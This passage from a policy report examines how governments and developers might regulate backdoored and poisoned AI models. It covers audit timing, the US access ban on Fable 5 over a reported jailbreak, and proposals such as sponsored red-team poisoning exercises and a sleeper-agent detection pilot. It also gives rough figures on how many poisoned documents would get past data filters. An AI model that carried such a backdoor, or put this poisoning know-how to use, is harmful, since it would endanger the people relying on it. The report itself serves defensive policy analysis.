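None of these figures measures the risk from backdoors, which depends on how often attackers succeed in poisoning models, how well developers can detect the poisoning and where people use the models. With a longer horizon, a backdoored agent could do more damage, because it could carry out a longer attack before anyone checked its work.

As models complete longer tasks, some rules become obsolete faster than others. A hash check will work as well on a model from 2027 as on one from 2024. A behavioural test can become outdated much faster, because a more capable model can do things that the test's designers never thought to check.

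### One audit a year, a new model every few weeks

Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express, a pace of about nine a year. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. At that pace, each audit would find several new models, and the published report might describe some that the company had already replaced.

This matters less for Illinois's kind of audit than it would for a test of the models themselves. A compliance auditor can read a year's access logs and check whether the company followed its safety plan for all nine models. Someone looking for a backdoor would have to examine each model separately, which takes time, because finding none in one model wouldn't rule out a backdoor in the next. For comparison, METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, which didn't look for hidden behaviour, took four people 11 weeks.

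### Why the rules take so long

Technical standards are one cause of delay. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to produce standards supporting the AI Act by April 2025. The cybersecurity draft didn't open for public comment until May 2026. Standards bodies can move faster, as ETSI did when it turned the UK's code into a full European standard in 11 months. But ETSI had a finished text to build on, and its standard doesn't give companies a legal presumption that they comply with the AI Act. Companies and regulators have more reason to argue over the wording of standards that do.

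US laws often leave the details to an agency, which can take years to write them. The closest precedent for section 1513 is the Pentagon's CMMC certification. Crowell & Moring trace it to the defence act for fiscal 2020, which became law in December 2019, and say the Pentagon finalised the certification in the autumn of 2025. If the AI security framework took as long, contractors would have to follow it from about the autumn of 2031.

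The framework could arrive sooner, since Congress wants the Pentagon to build it on CMMC rather than start again. It could also take longer, because AI security has fewer settled practices to copy than ordinary cybersecurity. Crowell & Moring report that many contractors were unprepared for CMMC even after all those years.

Companies also lobby to block or delay rules. In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits of frontier developers from 2026. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom said the bill singled out large models without considering how risky their uses were, so the companies' opposition may not have been decisive. A year later he signed SB 53, which left out the audits. Illinois's audits will begin two years after California's would have. In Europe, the heads of more than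 40 companies publicly asked the Commission in July 2025 to pause the AI Act's main duties for two years. The Omnibus later granted part of that delay, although its recitals attribute it to late standards and unready national authorities.

Agencies need people to write and enforce the rules, and US capacity has shrunk. Brackett (2026), in *Supply chain*, an Atlantic Council brief, lists three losses or strains:

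- The government dissolved the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major cyber incidents.
- CISA has had funding problems and a backlog of work.
- So has NIST's National Vulnerability Database, which adds details such as severity to the CVE catalogue's entries.

The board would have been an obvious body to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Because of the backlog, even if the CVE catalogue accepted a backdoor as a vulnerability, security teams might wait a long time for the details they use to set priorities.

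The last cause of the lag is that no reliable test for backdoors exists, which more staff wouldn't fix. A legislator can require a test for backdoors, but someone then has to decide which method counts and what result is good enough. Brackett expects AI supply chain policies to "languish in the implementation phase" without agreement on how to evaluate what can be trusted. The Chinese standard avoided that delay by leaving the choice of method to the company.

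### Fable 5 and the letter of 12 June

Governments can act much faster when they use powers they already have. On Friday 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to them. The ban covered foreigners in the United States, including those Anthropic employed. Kahn (2026) reported that night, in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, that Anthropic had disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied.

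According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, but had received only verbal evidence of it. Anthropic said the technique consisted mainly of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Before Fable 5's release, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing its safeguards.

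That is one side's account. Duque (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* that the underlying facts were in dispute and that the ban came less than two weeks after Executive Order 14409 promised light-touch regulation. The government may have had information it couldn't share.

According to National Law Review, a second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners" and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, but Mythos 5 was still limited to approved US institutions that month. The Commerce Department published neither letter, and nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules.

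The government took a widely used model out of service within hours, but Anthropic had no written reasons to answer, customers had no notice, and other developers couldn't learn what standard they had to meet. Export controls were also poorly suited to the case. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known time the US has used them in this way, and Tech Policy Press points out that the rules assume one party transfers an identifiable item to another. But anyone, anywhere, can use a hosted model at any time.

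Export controls would suit a backdoor even less well, because they restrict who can obtain a dangerous capability, while a backdoor endangers the people who already use the model. Under the same order, Americans could have kept using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to separate them from foreign users. The government also could not recall an open-weight model by letter.

National Law Review gives other examples of fast action. In April 2025, the government used a private letter to stop Nvidia from selling its H20 chips to China without a licence, and the company took a $5.5 billion charge. In January 2026, the Commerce Department changed its rules on more powerful chips without asking for comments first. Nvidia's sales resumed after about three months and Fable 5 returned after 19 days, apparently without a court order in either case, so the examples only partly support National Law Review's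 conclusion that the government imposes such restrictions instantly and that lifting them takes a lawsuit.

The government can drop a rule quickly too. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule created a worldwide licence requirement for exporting the weights of advanced closed models. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it was rescinding the rule and told staff not to enforce it. It never removed the text from the regulations, according to National Law Review, so it could resume enforcement without notice or public comment. Developers therefore can't tell from the regulations which duties the government enforces.

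A government can regulate fairly quickly and still consult the public, as China did with its measures on human-like AI. It published a draft in December 2025, and the final version, which includes a binding duty to prevent data poisoning, took effect less than seven months later. One drawback of this speed is that the measures don't define adequate prevention.

### The case for waiting

Some of the delay is reasonable, because a law that requires a particular detection method can quickly become outdated. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, much of the work on detecting backdoors concerned image classifiers. If the Act had required the best detector of that year, companies might now have to run it on language models, even though the TrojAI teams found that image detectors often fail on text. Even in 2026, a law based on Microsoft's February scanner would have looked incomplete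 by July, when ToxScreen included a backdoor that responds to a person rather than a fixed phrase.

A requirement that nobody can meet is worse than a weak one. Anthropic argues that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, and that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases by frontier developers. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, but the same reasoning applies to backdoors, since a law that allowed only models proven free of backdoors would ban every language model.

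Naam's evidence also supports the case for waiting, because waiting is less risky if models improve more slowly at real work than on benchmarks. That support is limited, though, because a backdoor can do serious damage even in a simple system.

Waiting also assumes that companies and regulators will use the time well, and experience with CMMC gives some reason to doubt that. The case for waiting is strongest for mandatory detection tests, because an investigator with a saved copy of a model's weights can scan it again when a better method appears. It is weaker for training data records, because a developer that doesn't note which pages it collected and when may be unable to reconstruct the list years later, after the pages have changed or disappeared.

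## What has been proposed, and what speaks against it?

Most proposals for closing these gaps fall into four groups: government-led exercises and information sharing, public funding for research, binding security standards, and an exemption from competition law. The US has adopted parts of the standards proposals, mainly through Pentagon procurement, but has not enacted the exemption. Of the four, only research could eventually let a city council check a downloaded model itself.

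| Proposal | Gap it would narrow | Gap it would leave | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack exercises with the developer's consent | Audits with too little access | Unsound base models already in use | Proposed |
| A centre for sharing threats | Flaws that one developer finds and others never hear about | Customers who aren't told | Proposed, and recommended in a narrower form in the AI Action Plan |
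| Public research on detection | Unsound base models, if the research succeeds | Flaws that nobody reports | Proposed |
| Binding security standards | Audits with too little access, if inspectors can test for themselves | Rules that arrive late | Partly adopted for Pentagon contractors, otherwise proposed |
| Competition-law exemption | Flaws that developers keep quiet about for legal reasons | Unsound base models | Proposed |

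### Attacking a company that has agreed to it

Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to pay expert teams to attack AI companies that volunteer. They cite as a precedent Eligible Receiver, a classified 1997 exercise in which an NSA team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The defences proved inadequate, and the findings led to the creation of the body that later became US Cyber Command.

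Few teams can both break into a well-defended company and poison a model, so the plan separates the two jobs. Intelligence agencies would try to reach the company's training data and computing clusters. Private security firms would start with access and try to plant a backdoor or a secret loyalty. They would also know all the company's defences in the early rounds, but later rounds would gradually remove these advantages. This would show how good the defences must be for the company to notice an attack.

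The pilot would start with one or two companies and add two or three more in the second year. By the third year, participation could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts.

The main objection is that the exercises may not be realistic. The teams would attack copies of the training systems, because poisoning a real training run could ruin an expensive model. Banerjee and Aarne aren't confident that copies are realistic enough, and they don't know how to stage an attack on pretraining data. Such an attack works only if it survives all the later training, and if it does, the developer might have to retrain the model from the start.

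Using small replicas could partly address this objection. Souly and colleagues learned a good deal about pretraining attacks from models of at most 13 billion parameters. The exercises would also suit insider attacks well, since insiders start with access too.

Buyers would learn little directly, because the results would be classified and only the participating companies would receive anonymised lessons. Neither the defence act for fiscal 2026 nor Executive Order 14409 sets up such an exercise.

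### A centre for sharing threats

Banerjee and Aarne also want the Department of Homeland Security to create an information sharing and analysis centre for AI developers, like the one banks use to warn each other about attacks. Developers would report incidents and new techniques, and agencies such as the NSA and FBI would tell them who was attacking and how. If one developer traced a backdoor to a poisoned website, the others could search their own data for the same pages.

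The AI Action Plan called for a similar centre in July 2025, but Banerjee and Aarne say that version serves critical infrastructure companies that use AI rather than the developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already has an information-sharing agreement, though the government isn't part of it.

Developers may hesitate to share much. A report of poisoned data could embarrass the company and give rivals clues about what it trains on. It would also give intelligence agencies a working trigger, which is the same worry that critics raise about China's vulnerability rules. Anonymous reports would help with the embarrassment. Keeping the trigger from intelligence agencies is harder, because other developers may need it to test their own models. The council wouldn't be a member, so it would still depend on its supplier for a warning.

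### What would $250 million buy?

*Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, a paper by Miyazono for the think tank Institute for Progress, proposes a $250 million pilot under a new AI Security Office, which the Defense and Commerce departments would set up together. The paper defines a "sleeper agent" as a model that misbehaves in response to a planted or accidental trigger. Red teams would try to poison training data and gain access to model weights, while blue teams would try to stop them.

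The timetable is tight. By day 60 the office would sign agreements worth $185 million in total, 14 with these teams at $10 million each and three for secure computing clusters at $15 million each. The teams would hold an exercise by day 150 and demonstrate poisoning on released models by day 180. If the pilot went well, Congress could expand it into a programme costing billions.

Miyazono argues that AI companies are too busy competing and have too few security specialists to each build their own detection tools, and that non-profits lack the money. He thinks TrojAI worked on the right problem, but on too small a scale and without close contact with the leading developers.

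Banerjee and Aarne similarly call for three programmes at agencies that fund high-risk research. These would cover detecting planted behaviour, securing AI infrastructure, and getting useful work from a model that nobody fully trusts.

Their example of a data filter shows why better tools are needed. Suppose that 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor in a model of 5 trillion parameters, which nobody has tested:

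- If a filter catches 99 per cent of poisoned documents, the attacker needs to plant 25,000 so that 250 get through.
- If it catches 99.9 per cent, the attacker needs 250,000.

Banerjee and Aarne estimate that even the larger number would be only about 0.0003 per cent of such a model's training text. A stricter filter would also throw out more good text, which could make the model worse.

The money might not produce a reliable detector. Researchers disagree even about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Miyazono points out that Amodei wrote about its urgency in April 2025, and that a month later the head of interpretability research at Google DeepMind argued that it wouldn't reliably find deceptive AI.

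A partial detector would still be useful. Simple probes had already detected some sleeper agents in the laboratory when Miyazono wrote that there were no known strategies for detecting or mitigating them, so he overstates the problem. It isn't clear whether these probes, or newer methods such as Microsoft's scanner, will work on the largest models, which is a good reason to fund the research.

The 180-day limit is a weaker part of the plan. Six months is probably too short to show that a defence holds up against attackers who adapt to it. It is long enough to show that an attack works, but researchers have already done that.

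The AI Action Plan supports investment in interpretability and control, and the defence act gives the Pentagon a team to assess models. Neither creates Miyazono's office or commits the $250 million.

### RAND's three compliance models, and a fourth

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares seven security schemes from US industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It uses lessons from them to design three compliance models for AI developers, and adds self-regulation as a fourth option. The report's ratings of these models are the researchers' judgements, since nobody has tried the models on AI companies.

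| Model | Who must comply | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that choose to sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Developers that choose to join | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
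| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low | Low |

Under government-enforced standards, Congress would create an institute in the Commerce Department. Developers would register their models and submit security plans. The institute would inspect companies in person, run its own break-in tests, and fine or suspend those that failed to comply. This would narrow the access gap more than the other approaches because developers couldn't refuse the tests, although testing a company's defences doesn't involve searching its models' weights.

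Authorisation for federal use would rely on the government's buying power, and a developer that broke the rules would lose its authorisation. Under industry-led certification, outside auditors would assess companies, and approved companies would be listed on a public register. Under self-regulation, the government would offer intelligence, help with testing and staff vetting, but companies would choose their own protections.

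Mitch and colleagues found that successful schemes need a capable organisation in charge, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties. Schemes in which one of these was weak had lower compliance and more security gaps.

Binding standards for hidden vulnerabilities are limited by what a regulator can check. A regulator can require signed weights and access logs and then inspect them, but a requirement of "no backdoors" would be of little use because there is no reliable way to check for them. Binding standards would therefore work better against an insider who swaps the weights than against an outsider who publishes poisoned web pages.

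RAND's report says that government-led rules make sense if frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and lighter schemes if the risk is smaller.

Banerjee and Aarne prefer voluntary NIST standards with three levels of protection. The lowest would stop a team of about 10 professionals with up to $1 million, and the highest would stop about 1,000 people with nearly $1 billion and several years. The explicit minimum in the EU's Code of Practice roughly matches the lowest level. The two higher levels, which are meant to stop attacks by intelligence agencies, depend partly on defences that don't exist yet.

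### How much has become law?

RAND's authorisation model has come closest to adoption. Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defence act takes a similar approach, but it covers only Pentagon contractors and sets no date for their duties to begin. The White House accord is closer to self-regulation.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in July 2026, would create a broader mandate but is still a proposal. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that developers of the most capable models would have to write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept reviews by independent organisations. These duties could improve reporting and audits, but whether they would cover dormant backdoors would depend on how the final text defined an incident and what access it gave reviewers.

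Obernolte's original draft would have overridden state laws on how developers build models. Trahan released a revised outline on 19 November that would leave stricter state laws in force, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. Technology companies want a single national standard, partly because separate state rules cost more to follow.

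Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress that meets in January. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects them to press for rules on frontier models but says divided government makes the scope and timing uncertain. Even a requirement with broad support could therefore be delayed.

### Three objections to mandates

Mandates can favour large firms because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If an audit cost $2 million a year, it would take 0.4 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $500 million a year, but 20 per cent at one that earns $10 million. Mitch and colleagues recommend scaling the requirements to a company's risk and capacity.

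Legislators usually limit mandates with a threshold, which protects small firms but leaves out many of the models that people use. The FRONTIER Act would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about a thirtieth of that, so a city council could build its assistant on a similar model that no mandate covers.

Developers of open-weight models can't recall copies that people have downloaded. A law that made the original developer liable for every copy would punish it for changes other people made, and might lead it to stop publishing weights. Buyers could then no longer scan the files themselves.

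Legislators could avoid much of this by ending most of a developer's duties when the model is released. They could require the developer to keep training data records, scan the model and sign its files before release. Even these duties could put domestic developers at a disadvantage, because the law is harder to enforce against foreign rivals.

The third objection is false assurance. A company could earn a place on RAND's public register through good access controls and staff vetting, and still sell a model with a backdoor learned from web training data. A purchasing officer who saw the company's name there might not ask about the training data. Miyazono's proposal has a similar weakness, because the head of the office he proposes would issue "model certifications".

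This is a good argument against certifying models as free of backdoors, but a weaker one against mandates in general. A regulator could certify the company's security practices and state on the certificate that nobody has shown that the model has no backdoors.

### Would competition law stop a warning?

US competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and AI companies may worry that it could apply to talks about security. In June 2026 Representative Bob Latta offered an amendment to the defence bill for fiscal 2027 that would give them some protection. Its text, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), names backdoors and manipulated data.

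Suppose two developers have trained on the same poisoned website. Under the amendment, one could tell the other the trigger and the web addresses, as long as it acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. The two could also agree to delay their next models until they had cleaned their data, but only after notifying the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission in writing. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove they qualified for the exemption. The exemption wouldn't protect price-fixing or dividing up a market.

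The exemption covers a backdoor only if it creates a substantial risk of certain serious harms, such as disruption of critical infrastructure, or if it serves China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A developer that has just found a strange trigger may not know who planted it or what it could do. It would therefore be least sure of protection soon after the discovery, when a warning could help most.

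It isn't clear whether the House voted on Latta's amendment. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The next day, Latta and other sponsors introduced a separate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, which suggests the House bill did not include the amendment.

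*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. Congress had not passed a final defence act by 4 December, so the exemption could still appear in it. The separate bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

Schnabel and Crane (2026) support the bill in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, arguing that it would keep competition law from deterring legitimate security work. Banerjee and Aarne also ask the Department of Homeland Security to provide legal protection, because existing exemptions for sharing information about cyberattacks may not cover data poisoning. However, a department can't change competition law by itself.

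Current and former competition officials are sceptical of an exemption from competition law. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it could protect the largest companies from competitors. Jonathan Kanter, the former head of the Justice Department's competition division, said that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, which reports both remarks, also describes a 2014 government statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information is unlikely to break competition law.

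The sceptics have the better argument about warnings of a trigger or a poisoned website, since these don't reveal prices, customers or business plans. The Justice Department could settle most remaining doubts by updating the 2014 statement to mention data poisoning. The sceptics' argument is weaker for an agreement to delay new models, which could be a cover for collusion. Mondaq also notes that the statement doesn't necessarily resolve questions about release dates.

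A developer could keep a backdoor secret with or without an exemption. Latta's amendment would let companies warn each other but wouldn't require them to warn anyone, including the council.
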